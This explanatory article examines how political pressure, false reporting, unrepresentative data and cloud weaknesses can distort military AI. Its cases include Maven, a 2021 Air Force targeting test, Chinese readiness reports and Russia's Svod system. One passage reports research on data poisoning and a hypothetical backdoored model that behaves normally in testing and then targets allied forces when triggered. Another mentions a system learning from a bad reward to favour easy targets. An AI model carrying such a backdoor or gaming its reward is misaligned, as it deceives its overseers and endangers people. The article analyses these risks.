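# How political pressure, unreliable data and cloud weaknesses distort military AI models

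## How orders, data and hosting reach a model's output

Military AI models are programs that armed forces use to find objects in imagery, rank targets, draft plans and answer questions about a battlefield. The models derive their rules from examples. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the government since September 2025) began in 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's main product today is the Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the platform has more than 100,000 users. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

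A model can be wrong because its design is poor, because a government steered it, because the data it learned from or read was false, or because someone tampered with the cloud service that runs it. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way for a system to produce wrong or harmful output. Users often cannot tell which one has occurred because they see only the answer. An outage in the cloud service may also leave them without an answer.

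### Three kinds of model

An image recogniser takes a picture or video frame and returns the objects it has found, each with a class such as "tank" and a confidence score. The Maven Smart System shows these objects in yellow boxes, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s. Early ones followed intricate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Maven's version ranks the weapons that could hit a given target, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel.

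Large language models, the newest type of military AI, train on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write text or code. Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war. The typical fault of a language model is the hallucination, a false statement that sounds fluent and confident. Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) warn in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for NATO commanders, that invented details can end up in orders because these models, unlike older software, rarely show an error message when something goes wrong.

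Maven chains these components. The language model can look for patterns across thousands of the recogniser's detections, and the decision-support part can build a strike option on one of them. A mistake by the recogniser can therefore reach an officer as part of a tidy recommendation, several steps away from the image that caused it.

### From sensor to screen

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines an example of how a system produces an answer. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then returns a ranked list, each entry with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians.

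A military AI model's data comes from sensors and people. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its copy of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports. Some sources are cameras, which can fail for physical reasons. Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that on a drone boat with a single lens, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt the tracking of a ship. Other sources are written reports from officers, patrols and informants. Political pressure can distort these reports before any software processes them. An officer who expects punishment for bad news has a reason to send good news, which then enters the model's data as fact.

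People then label the data with the answers the model will learn from. Maven's managers first tried volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes wrote expletives on the imagery out of boredom. Labelling is now an industry, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for it. But some things can't be labelled directly, however much is spent. A battalion's readiness for war can't be checked in a picture the way the presence of a tank can, so developers have to use a proxy label that stands in for it, such as a commander's signed readiness report.

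Training adjusts a model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Vasankari's doctoral thesis on AI in defence, *War Machine Learning* (2026), gives the standard form as a search for the model *h* that minimises the loss ℒ(*h*(*x*), *y*) over all the examples, where *x* is the input and *y* is the label. The loss measures only the distance between output and label, so if a battalion whose tanks do not start is labelled "ready", a model that outputs "ready" has a loss of zero on that example. Testing the model on examples held back from training will not expose the error if their labels came from the same commanders who supplied the training labels.

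Language models usually also go through tuning, further training that changes how a finished base model answers. Developers reward some answers and penalise others, so a government can have a model trained to avoid a subject or favour a view. Tuning can also go wrong without political pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that learns from a badly chosen reward to put low-value targets first because they are easy to confirm.

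An order can take effect faster through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Whoever controls the prompt can alter every later answer by editing a few lines of text, without retraining the model, and the user may never see the change.

The model receives operational data only at this point. This data consists of the records, reports and sensor feeds that the model processes while in use. In Maven it includes live video, information on friendly forces and civilian populations, and documents that users upload. An outdated record or a forged document distorts the answer even if every earlier step was sound.

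Data centres are expensive to build, so Chochtoulas and colleagues regard cloud services as often the more practical choice. An intruder in such a service could cause any of the faults above by altering the model, its system prompt or the stored records. Hosting also limits what data a model can be trained on. The Pentagon gives each cloud service an impact level, which determines how sensitive the data it handles may be. James Mazol, a senior research official there, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Classified networks also limit which models the department can use. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, conceded that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another.

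The user comes last, and accepts, rejects or checks the entry on the list. Maven lets analysts confirm or correct the recogniser's labels. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer without checking it, weakens this safeguard. If developers train the next version on labels that analysts confirmed without checking, any errors in those labels become part of its training data.

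### Training data and operational data

People who complain about "bad data" rarely specify whether they mean training data or operational data, but the two need different fixes. A fault in training data affects the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and remains there until someone retrains the model on better examples. A fault in operational data is in a file or a feed, so correcting the record can make the next answer right without changing the model.

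If a hospital has moved to a new building but the target database still has the old address, retraining the image recogniser won't fix the error, since it may already recognise buildings correctly. Similarly, correcting the database won't help a recogniser that was not trained on images of tanks in snow. Retraining involves collecting and labelling images and then testing the result, which can take longer than the opening phase of a war. A database entry can be changed in minutes, but it takes longer to find out that it is wrong.

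A fault in the data fed to a model can look like a fault in the model itself. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and with cyber agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, mentions a feed whose units change from miles to kilometres. The model's accuracy falls, which suggests that it needs retraining, but converting the units is simpler. Operational records are also often used later as training data. If a model has already been trained on a false record, correcting the record without retraining the model leaves the old answer in place.

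### Five ways for data to be wrong

Random error varies from one reading to the next. Maven's first software in Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately, and it would detect an object in one frame and miss it in another. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the markings flickered and the analysts quickly stopped using the software. Combining several frames removes much of this kind of error.

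Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. If each reading is the truth plus a constant bias *b* and a chance error *e*, averaging *n* independent readings shrinks the typical size of *e* by a factor of √*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Chochtoulas and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends how to defend a base using the locations of past incidents. If those locations reflect where troops used to file reports rather than where attacks are likely now, more years of the same records only make the system assign more confidence to the wrong places.

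The NSA guidance defines "bias" statistically, as a systematic distortion of a result, but in the same passage cites a presidential order demanding AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Engineers can measure statistical bias against a known truth, but to measure ideological bias, someone first has to decide what counts as neutral. If a government decides, its correction may itself distort the model's output.

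Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* points out that no-strike lists, which record the places that forces must not attack, can be out of date. Outdated entries were correct when they were made, so checking their original accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish two ways an adversary can deliberately feed a model false data. Data poisoning corrupts what the model learns, while misleading inputs, such as spoofed sensor signals, cause errors during operations. They also describe a tampered model that behaves normally in testing and then targets allied forces when a trigger appears. Researchers have produced this kind of hidden behaviour in experiments, but the scenario of targeting allied forces is hypothetical.

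A dataset is unrepresentative when it does not resemble the conditions in which the model will work, even if every example in it is accurate and current. A 2021 US Air Force test became a common example of this.

### The Air Force test and what followed

An experimental Air Force target-recognition program did well when its sensor viewed the scene at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," said Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data. His remarks appeared in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* and then,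 on 13 December, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest *Radar Sweep* (2021).

The figures are a general's round numbers, and the published account doesn't include the number of images. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the angle may not account for the whole drop. The 90% could be either the program's average confidence score or the share of cases in which its confidence was high. Either way, the confidence was the more dangerous fault. A recogniser calculates its score from patterns in its training data, and the score may not fall when the image is of an unfamiliar kind. An officer who set the software to hide all low-confidence detections would probably still have seen most of the wrong ones.

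The program was experimental, and its score does not show how accurate models are in 2026. But the same fault later appeared in software that was in service. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's recognisers had become usable in desert conditions, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell a tank that had lost its turret from an intact one, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the software.

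New examples repaired the fault, which is good evidence that it lay in the training data. Maven's scores had dropped sharply when the software moved to a new country, with no attacker involved. This shows a weakness in the NSA guidance's rule of thumb that a slow decline in accuracy is a sign of natural drift and a sudden one is a sign of an attack. The rule is useful only if the operator knows that nothing else has changed.

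Collecting more data has helped but hasn't solved the problem. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown its most senior officer software that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", in Manson's words. Nobody had a good baseline for human analysts, so Maven's managers struggled to tell whether the software was better or worse than the people it assisted. An accuracy figure alone also doesn't show whether the errors were missed tanks or tractors marked as tanks, which a commander would treat very differently.

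### Measured effects, incidents and inferences

Claims about distorted military models rest on three grades of evidence. One is a measured effect, which someone finds by scoring a model against known answers or by changing one thing and recording how the output changes. The Air Force result was measured this way, but it is weaker evidence because it reached the public as a spoken summary.

A documented incident proves that something happened once, but often leaves the cause open. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) draws on Manson's book to reconstruct a US strike in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military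 rejected his claim. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the disputed judgement that its passengers were a threat came later in the process.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This does not establish Maven's effect, because the number of strikes it aided is still classified, and comparing deaths before and after its arrival cannot separate the effect of the software from that of other changes in the campaign.

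An inference from incentives is the weakest grade of evidence. For example, if officers gain by exaggerating and their reports feed a model, the model's output is probably too optimistic. The reasoning may be good, but no one has observed the output. Many published warnings combine grades of evidence, and the combination is only as strong as its weakest part. Rosen and Anderson-Samways acknowledge this when they write that the technical failures on their list have occurred in experiments with commercial models and "could plausibly" affect military systems. The failures were measured in the experiments, and their effect on military systems is inferred. Similarly, proof that an officer falsified a readiness report would not show that any model had used it.

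## False readiness reports in China's military

A readiness report is an officer's statement that a unit has the people, equipment and training to fight. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has made such reports less truthful by purging his generals, and that the army's AI will inherit the falsehood. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, published the essay in August 2026. Its argument has four premises:

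1. Purges make it dangerous to send bad news to superiors.
2. Officers protect themselves by reporting that their units are readier than they are.
3. Decision-support systems take in these reports, together with logistics data, personnel records and other figures that officers supply.
4. Xi hopes that those systems will make up for commanders he does not trust.

If all four hold, the AI's advice to the leadership will repeat the officers' false reports, and nothing in it will show that the information came from the same people the AI was supposed to compensate for.

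Others had linked the purges to bad information before Lim. Lim credits Rob Pierce with predicting scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye with the claim that officers have stopped giving their superiors honest assessments. Both accounts end with a misinformed leader, and Lim extends them to include the software that sits between the officer and the leader.

### The purges and the incentive to lie

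The purges themselves are well documented. Xi commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which normally has seven members. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, whose department plans operations. China formally removed both men from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

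Lim wrote that Xi could refill the commission at a single plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and took the delay as a sign that Xi accepts the vacancies. Events so far support this view. The committee met in October 2026, promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo and confirmed the earlier purges, but Zhang was still the commission's only member besides Xi (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

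The purges reach well below the commission. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (2026), Lin, Hart and colleagues count 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom China has officially purged since 2022. They list another 65 as missing or possibly purged, mostly because those officers missed meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became so later, 41 are in one of these two groups. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder, and acting officers filled 23 more. According to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), some newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, but many other senior roles still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders.

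This database stops at lieutenant general because public information doesn't extend below that rank. The officers who sign a battalion's readiness report are much more junior. Lim reasonably infers that they have learned from watching what happened to their superiors, but the count of purged generals doesn't show this.

The disciplinary rules are better evidence of what a junior officer has to fear. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) reports that guidelines issued in January 2025 list failures of military preparedness among punishable violations. Analysts also told the Associated Press that Xi's crackdown on officials now extends to those who underperform. An officer whose unit isn't ready therefore has a reason to hide it.

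At the end of 2025, the commission issued a further set of rules that punishes such concealment. In Lim's translation, the rules warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025), a report from the South China Morning Post, translates the target as "fake combat capabilities" and gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date. The army's newspaper did not publish the rules in full. A military analyst in Beijing said that the revision drew on the latest findings of corruption investigations. If so, investigators had probably found faked capabilities, but the number of cases and the units involved are not public.

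An officer with an unready unit can get into trouble for admitting the problem or for lying about it. Let *F* be the penalty for admitting it, *G* the penalty for being caught in a lie, and *p* the chance of being caught. Lying is the safer choice when *pG* is smaller than *F*. The new rules raise *G*, but if inspectors seldom visit, *p* is small and lying may still be safer. The purges probably raise *F*. They may also raise *p*, since they come with closer supervision. Caixin's *China's Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026) reports that the commission issued another document on managing senior officers in May 2026. Lim treats the net effect as more lying, but there could be less in units that expect an inspection. Russian officers have sent false reports from the front in Ukraine, but Lim names no PLA unit that has done so.

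### What the army's newspaper prints

Lim's own evidence comes from the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim collected more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. Lim then sorted articles by theme by searching their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, without using human coders or an automated classifier.

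About 340 articles link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. The yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. The paper's total AI coverage also grew, from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, but the share that dealt with data rose from about 0.9% to 3.1%. Some of these articles are technically sound. According to one, a model with skewed training data could direct fire at secondary targets. Another describes a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow dataset does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere.

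The PLA Daily also writes about dishonesty. Lim counted six uses of the term for data fabrication in 2025 and 24 in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. But Lim found no article that says both that purges give officers a reason to misreport and that their misreports damage the data on which military AI depends. Lim searched for terms for false reporting paired with AI, training data, poisoned data and reporting pressure. The matches were about fraud in civilian statistics, manipulation by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

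Lim's keyword search found no explicit statements of this point, but it could easily have missed allusions, and anyone making the point in a party newspaper would have to do so by allusion. Lim likewise describes the numbers as a record of how often the newspaper uses certain ways of framing an issue.

The rise from six mentions to 24 involves small numbers and does not necessarily mean that fabrication is spreading. The new disciplinary rules took effect on the first day of the period in which the count rose, and articles explaining them would naturally use the term. The party was also running a campaign across its whole membership, which the military paper may have been following. People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, reported in January that the Politburo wanted officials to practise a "correct view of achievements", a phrase the party uses against officials who chase impressive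 results for their own sake.

The silence about purges and AI is even harder to interpret. Lim suggests that either nobody is allowed to publish the connection or the PLA has failed to see it. An editor who answers to Xi's commission would be unlikely to run an article that blamed Xi's purges for bad data, whatever the officers on the staff privately thought. The silence is therefore about equally likely under both explanations and doesn't favor either. Lim accepts that open sources cannot settle the matter and bases the argument only on the claim that the connection can't be published.

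Lim still concludes that the army cannot address a problem its officers cannot discuss in its newspaper, which goes too far. Armies can discuss such problems through classified channels, and an engineer can get an unreliable source dropped from a dataset by calling it a data-governance problem, without mentioning purges. The rules against false war-preparedness are an attempt to deal with false reports at the source, and they seem to have needed no public debate about AI.

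### What the army is buying

False reports can harm a model only if the model uses them, so it matters what kind of AI the PLA wants. The best public evidence is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, referring to the original Chinese.

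Many of the requests are for decision support. Some are for help allocating resources, setting military objectives and coordinating land, sea and air forces, and others are for forecasts of political tension or social unrest based on news and social media. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over a distance of more than 200 miles. Many requests are for finding ships and submarines by combining satellite, sonar and other sensor data. Most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any of these systems performed and could not tell which ones the PLA adopted.

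They also write that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in decision support because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Lim's premise about Xi's hopes is based on this hedged claim. In public, however, the PLA Daily emphasises human control. It published 45 articles in 2018 stating that a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. Lim sees a conflict between this message and the purchases, but an army can buy software to guide weak officers and still require an officer to sign the order. Many of those officers would also know how unreliable readiness reports are, because they have written some. A leader higher up, who sees only the totals, is more likely to be misled.

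Lim makes an exception for systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as targeting software, image recognisers and undersea tracking. Inflated readiness reports are not among their main inputs, so the purges should have little effect on them. This exception covers most of what the CSET study describes. Its examples use satellite images, sonar, radio signals, news and social media, and none rates Chinese units from their own reports.

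That gap may come partly from the study's scope. Probasco and colleagues left out most requests for AI in engineering, education and training, and classified requests never appear in public. Earlier CSET research found the PLA buying AI for logistics and predictive maintenance, which would presumably need records of what is in stock and what is broken. Language models could increase the exposure to false reports because they can read ordinary documents. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a system based on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models censor political subjects. The unit wanted it for "key information extraction" and document generation, among other tasks. Such a system could summarise readiness reports, though the quoted text of the request does not mention them.

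Sensors do not give complete protection either. A planning tool might take the enemy's position from a satellite but rely on commanders to report the condition of its own side's battalions, and those reports would be open to the fault Lim describes. Even when footage of a scripted exercise is accurate, a model trained on it learns how the exercise was staged.

Chinese specialists have written openly about other weaknesses in their data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, focusing on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy and other forces keep some records on paper and seldom digitise them. Others pointed out that China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.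 Some doubted that anyone could reliably label data from a battle, given the confusion and enemy deception. Several said that China lacks standards for testing military AI.

To get round the shortage, they proposed simulating data, artificially expanding small datasets, using methods that learn from few examples, adding human expertise, and hiring commercial firms to process data. These are sensible responses to having too little data, but they don't correct false labels. Expanding a dataset copies its false labels along with the true ones, and when a method learns from few examples, each false one has more influence. The paper records offer some protection, because they can't be used to train a model until someone digitises them.

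Bresnick's summary of these data problems does not include officers falsifying reports, which fits Lim's finding. But the articles appeared before the current round of purges began around 2023, and Bresnick warns that their writers may have censored themselves.

Neither Lim nor the CSET researchers identify a PLA model that was trained on false readiness reports or that gave a wrong answer because of one. The purges are documented, and the rules are good evidence that China's leadership worries about faked readiness, but the claim that false reports have corrupted a model is an inference from incentives.

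### How a model can pass its test and still be wrong

This invented example assumes the inference is correct. An army has 1,000 units, of which 600 are ready to fight. All 600 report that they are ready. Of the 400 that are not, 100 admit it and 300 report that they are ready.

| | Report "ready" | Report "not ready" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in fact | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Not ready in fact | 300 | 100 | 400 |
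| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Developers train a model to predict a unit's status, using the reports as proxy labels, and test it on reports they held back from training. A model that reproduced the reports perfectly would score 100% on this test. But it would be right about the true status of only 70% of units: the 600 ready ones and the 100 unready ones that reported honestly. All its "not ready" predictions would be correct, but 300 of its 900 "ready" predictions would be wrong, so a planner counting on 900 ready units would have only 600.

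The damage depends on how many officers lie, and nobody outside China knows how many in the PLA do. If only 20 of the 400 unready units falsely reported that they were ready, the same model would be right 98% of the time, and only about 3% of the units it rated "ready" would be unready.

Honest mistakes do much less harm than lies. If nobody lied but clerks were careless, and each report had a 30% chance of being wrong whether or not the unit was ready, there would also be 300 wrong reports on average. But if each unit filed 11 reports while its condition stayed the same, and the clerks' mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, and more reports would raise that figure. An officer who lies to protect their career tells the same lie in all 11 reports, so the majority is always wrong.

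Training resembles a majority vote among units that look alike. Suppose the model sees only records such as staffing and orders for spare parts, not the reports, and these records separate ready units from unready ones without revealing who is lying. With careless clerks, about 70% of the unready units are labeled "not ready", so a model that picks the most common label gets them right despite the noise. With lying officers, 75% of the unready units are labeled "ready". The model learns to answer "ready" for all of them, including the 100 that told the truth. It scores 90% against the reports but only 60% against the truth, which makes it less accurate than the reports themselves. Once more than half of the unready units are falsely reported as ready, extra data of the same kind only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

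A model that gives probabilities would still show some difference between ready and unready units, putting the ready ones at close to 100% and the unready ones at about 75%. But an officer would probably take 75% to mean "fairly ready", when in this army it means "not ready". Someone can discover this only by checking the real condition of at least some units.

### Fuel, inspections and exercises

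Detecting a false report requires evidence from someone other than the officer who gains by it. A tank battalion that reports a month of field training must have burned fuel, so if the depot issued almost none, the report is suspect. Records of spare parts, ammunition and engine hours can provide similar checks, as can satellite pictures of vehicle parks. Developers have to use this evidence to correct the labels or to test the model against something other than more reports. Adding it to the model's inputs is not enough, because the model in the example already had data that separated good units from bad and still learned the false label.

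Surprise inspections would do this most directly, and few would be needed. In the invented army, if inspectors visited ten randomly chosen units that had reported "ready", the chance of finding all ten ready would be less than 2%. Fifty visits would uncover about 17 false reports on average, and inspectors could then estimate the share of "ready" reports that were false to within roughly 13 percentage points.

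In a real army, a false readiness report may lead to other false records. An officer who knows that headquarters checks fuel use can run engines just to burn fuel, which doesn't show that the crew can fight. The supply depot may also have reasons to back up the unit's report. Lin and colleagues list the top operational and political leaders of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force as purged or possibly purged, along with two leaders of the military's Discipline Inspection Commission, so the people who keep supply records and the people who investigate officers work under the same threat. Their evidence is not independent of the unit's report if they would be punished for the same bad news.

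Foreign analysts must rely on what they can see from outside. Lin and colleagues compared how quickly the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan after events that angered Beijing. It took three or four days in 2024, but 19 days in one case and 12 in another in 2025. The command responsible for the April 2025 exercise did not announce its name until the exercise's second day. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six was a complex exercise involving several services. Yet the PLA's overall activity around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan rose in 2025, and Lin and colleagues conclude that routine operations have continued largely as normal.

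They attribute the delays to missing commanders, which is plausible but rests on only two slow exercises. The delays are also weak evidence of false reporting, because a force can be slow to move even if every battalion has reported honestly. To test Lim's claim, someone would have to compare the units' reports with their fuel records or the results of surprise inspections. Outsiders have no access to the reports, but the PLA does and could make the comparison without publishing anything about why its officers might lie.

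## Front-line reporting in Russia and Ukraine

Outsiders can check many Russian reports from Ukraine, whereas they cannot compare a Chinese readiness report with the unit it describes. If a Russian brigade says it has taken a village, drones from both sides will probably film it, and analysts can match the footage to satellite images. Such checks have exposed many false claims of captured ground. The Russian army has introduced Svod, a decision-support system that shares information about the front among its units. A false claim that enters Svod could reach far more people than a written report does.

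### What Svod combines

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod in August 2025. CSIS's early 2026 study *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* could not establish whether Svod is new or a reworking of the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, an earlier project with unreliable data links.

NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from a NATO-affiliated centre for command and control, says that Svod combines reconnaissance feeds, map layers and unit status data in one shared picture. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны РФ* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, lists satellite data, aerial photographs and intelligence reports as inputs. Unit status data and intelligence reports depend at least partly on what people choose to write, so false reporting could enter Svod through them.

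Belousov said that Svod would connect officers from platoon level up to formations, www1.ru (2025) reported. His deputy Dmitry Shcherbinin told Sotak (2026) of the business daily Kommersant, in *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, that ordinary soldiers can use it too. Belousov had set a deadline of September 2026 for introducing Svod in all six Russian groupings of forces. Shcherbinin said that by then all six were using it "to one extent or another", and counted the order as fulfilled. His statement could be true even if each grouping had only a few users, and he added that the number of users still has to grow.

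Svod probably contains only a modest amount of AI. NATO C2COE concluded in March 2026 that it mainly filters data and ranks targets, and Shcherbinin says it does not command troops automatically. The ministry is also introducing AI that identifies objects, recommends targets and suggests weapons based on their speed, range, accuracy and cost. Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026) reports that some of this software is in combat trials but does not link it to Svod.

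Russian software for reading text has developed faster than CSIS expected. CSIS cited Russian assessments that it was at an early research stage, with no certified military system in use. By November 2026, more than 2,000 people in 35 central military bodies had access to a system based on a language model, according to Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). If staff use it to summarise reports from the front, its summaries will repeat any exaggerations in those reports.

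Shcherbinin measures Svod's success mainly by the speed of decisions, according to *Названы возможности системы СВОД обеспечивать продвижение ВС РФ* (2026) from Zvezda, the military's television channel. Speed does not measure accuracy, and a faster system also spreads false reports faster. Public Russian assessments have been favourable. Major General Konstantin Nechaev, for example, told Belousov that units using Svod had only good things to say about it. This is weak evidence because Nechaev is the minister's subordinate and was praising the minister's project to him.

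### Captured villages that Russia did not hold

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, maps the front from open sources. One of the clearest cases of false reporting in ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) is that of Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade. The Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets reported in March 2026 that the army to which the brigade belongs had investigated it and found that it had exaggerated how much ground it controlled near Oleksandrivka. ISW thinks the brigade was probably covering up heavy casualties and ground lost to Ukrainian counterattacks.

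The account of the investigation comes from one observer on the opposing side. The evidence for what followed is better. Since June 2026, a Russian military blogger has credited the brigade with seizing seven settlements, which ISW could check against its own map. All seven are more than 10 kilometres ahead of Russia's actual front line.

The exaggeration goes well beyond one brigade. In September 2025 ISW estimated that the Russian defence ministry had overstated its gains by more than 1,200 square kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Exaggerates Ukraine War Gains by Over 1,200 km²*. Euromaidan Press's *ISW: Russian generals feed the Kremlin a false picture* reports that a purported ministry map from April 2026 shows Russian control of several towns that Russian forces never captured. If the map is genuine, the false claims had reached the ministry's own planning material or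 its briefings for the Kremlin.

President Vladimir Putin has called his view of the battlefield "quite objective" because it comes from "a variety of sources". These include the chief of the General Staff and almost all the intelligence agencies involved in the war, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026*. Having several sources helps only if they are independent. If the General Staff and an intelligence agency both rely on the same brigade's report, their agreement doesn't confirm that the report is accurate.

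Russian military bloggers, most of whom support the war, complain about the effects of false reports that ground has been captured. One, cited in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7, 2026*, wrote that units cannot ask for strikes on places they claim to hold, and that neighbouring units may plan their operations around the false claims. Others say that commanders order pointless assaults on places their maps already show as Russian. A Ukrainian blog post, Gazeta.ua's *Ошибки завоеваний в "кредит"* (2026), suggests that Ukrainian troops captured even Russian drone pilots and gunners partly because the Russian units had relied on false reports. The captures happened, but this explanation is a guess. The bloggers are close to the troops, and so many make the same complaint that the practice of false reporting is hard to doubt, but their posts don't show how often it happens.

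### From a false claim to a training set

Suppose a battalion has a deadline to take a village, and its commander reports success when only a patrol has gone in. The brigade's staff colours the village Russian on the shared map, so the neighbouring unit wrongly believes its flank is safe. Software that ranks targets may leave out Ukrainian positions in the village, since one of Svod's aims is to reduce the risk of friendly fire. The battalion can't request strikes there without admitting the lie, so strike records will contain little evidence that the enemy is still present.

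False reports would later distort a model trained on them. CSIS reports that Russian military writers want an AI component that forecasts how far and how fast an attack will advance and what losses it will incur. Developers would presumably train it on records of past attacks. If four of ten attacks succeed but commanders report three of the failures as successes, a model trained on those reports learns a success rate of 70% instead of 40%. Someone will eventually correct the map, perhaps when Ukrainian troops open fire from the village, but the model will still have learned from the false reports.

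No account from ISW, CSIS, NATO C2COE or the Russian ministry shows this happening inside Svod. The link between the false reports ISW documents and the software CSIS documents is an inference. The leaked map is not evidence either, because nothing ties it to Svod. *Государственный свод* (Fefelov, 2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Zavtra, comes closest. It starts from Svod and warns that a computer will turn distorted figures into "strategic lying", but it is discussing economic planning.

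Svod could also make lying harder. A neighbouring unit that sees the same drone feed may notice Ukrainian soldiers in a village that the map shows as Russian, but this helps only if someone is willing to contradict the map. Before Svod existed, Luzin warned in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that officers might follow a command system's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility. A junior officer would have a similar reason not to challenge a superior's false entry.

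### Drone video and pilot scores

Some of Russia's data problems involve no lying. CSIS found that developers of the country's large automated command systems often start work with late, incomplete or inconsistent information about what users need and how systems should connect. The military still collects this information largely through paper questionnaires. Because it is not training data, the likely result is badly designed software rather than a model that has learned false answers.

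CSIS's finding on data ownership is more relevant to false reports. Several organisations collect and hold data, but their responsibilities are unclear, and their datasets overlap and disagree. If two databases differ on who holds a village, there may be no one responsible for finding out which is right.

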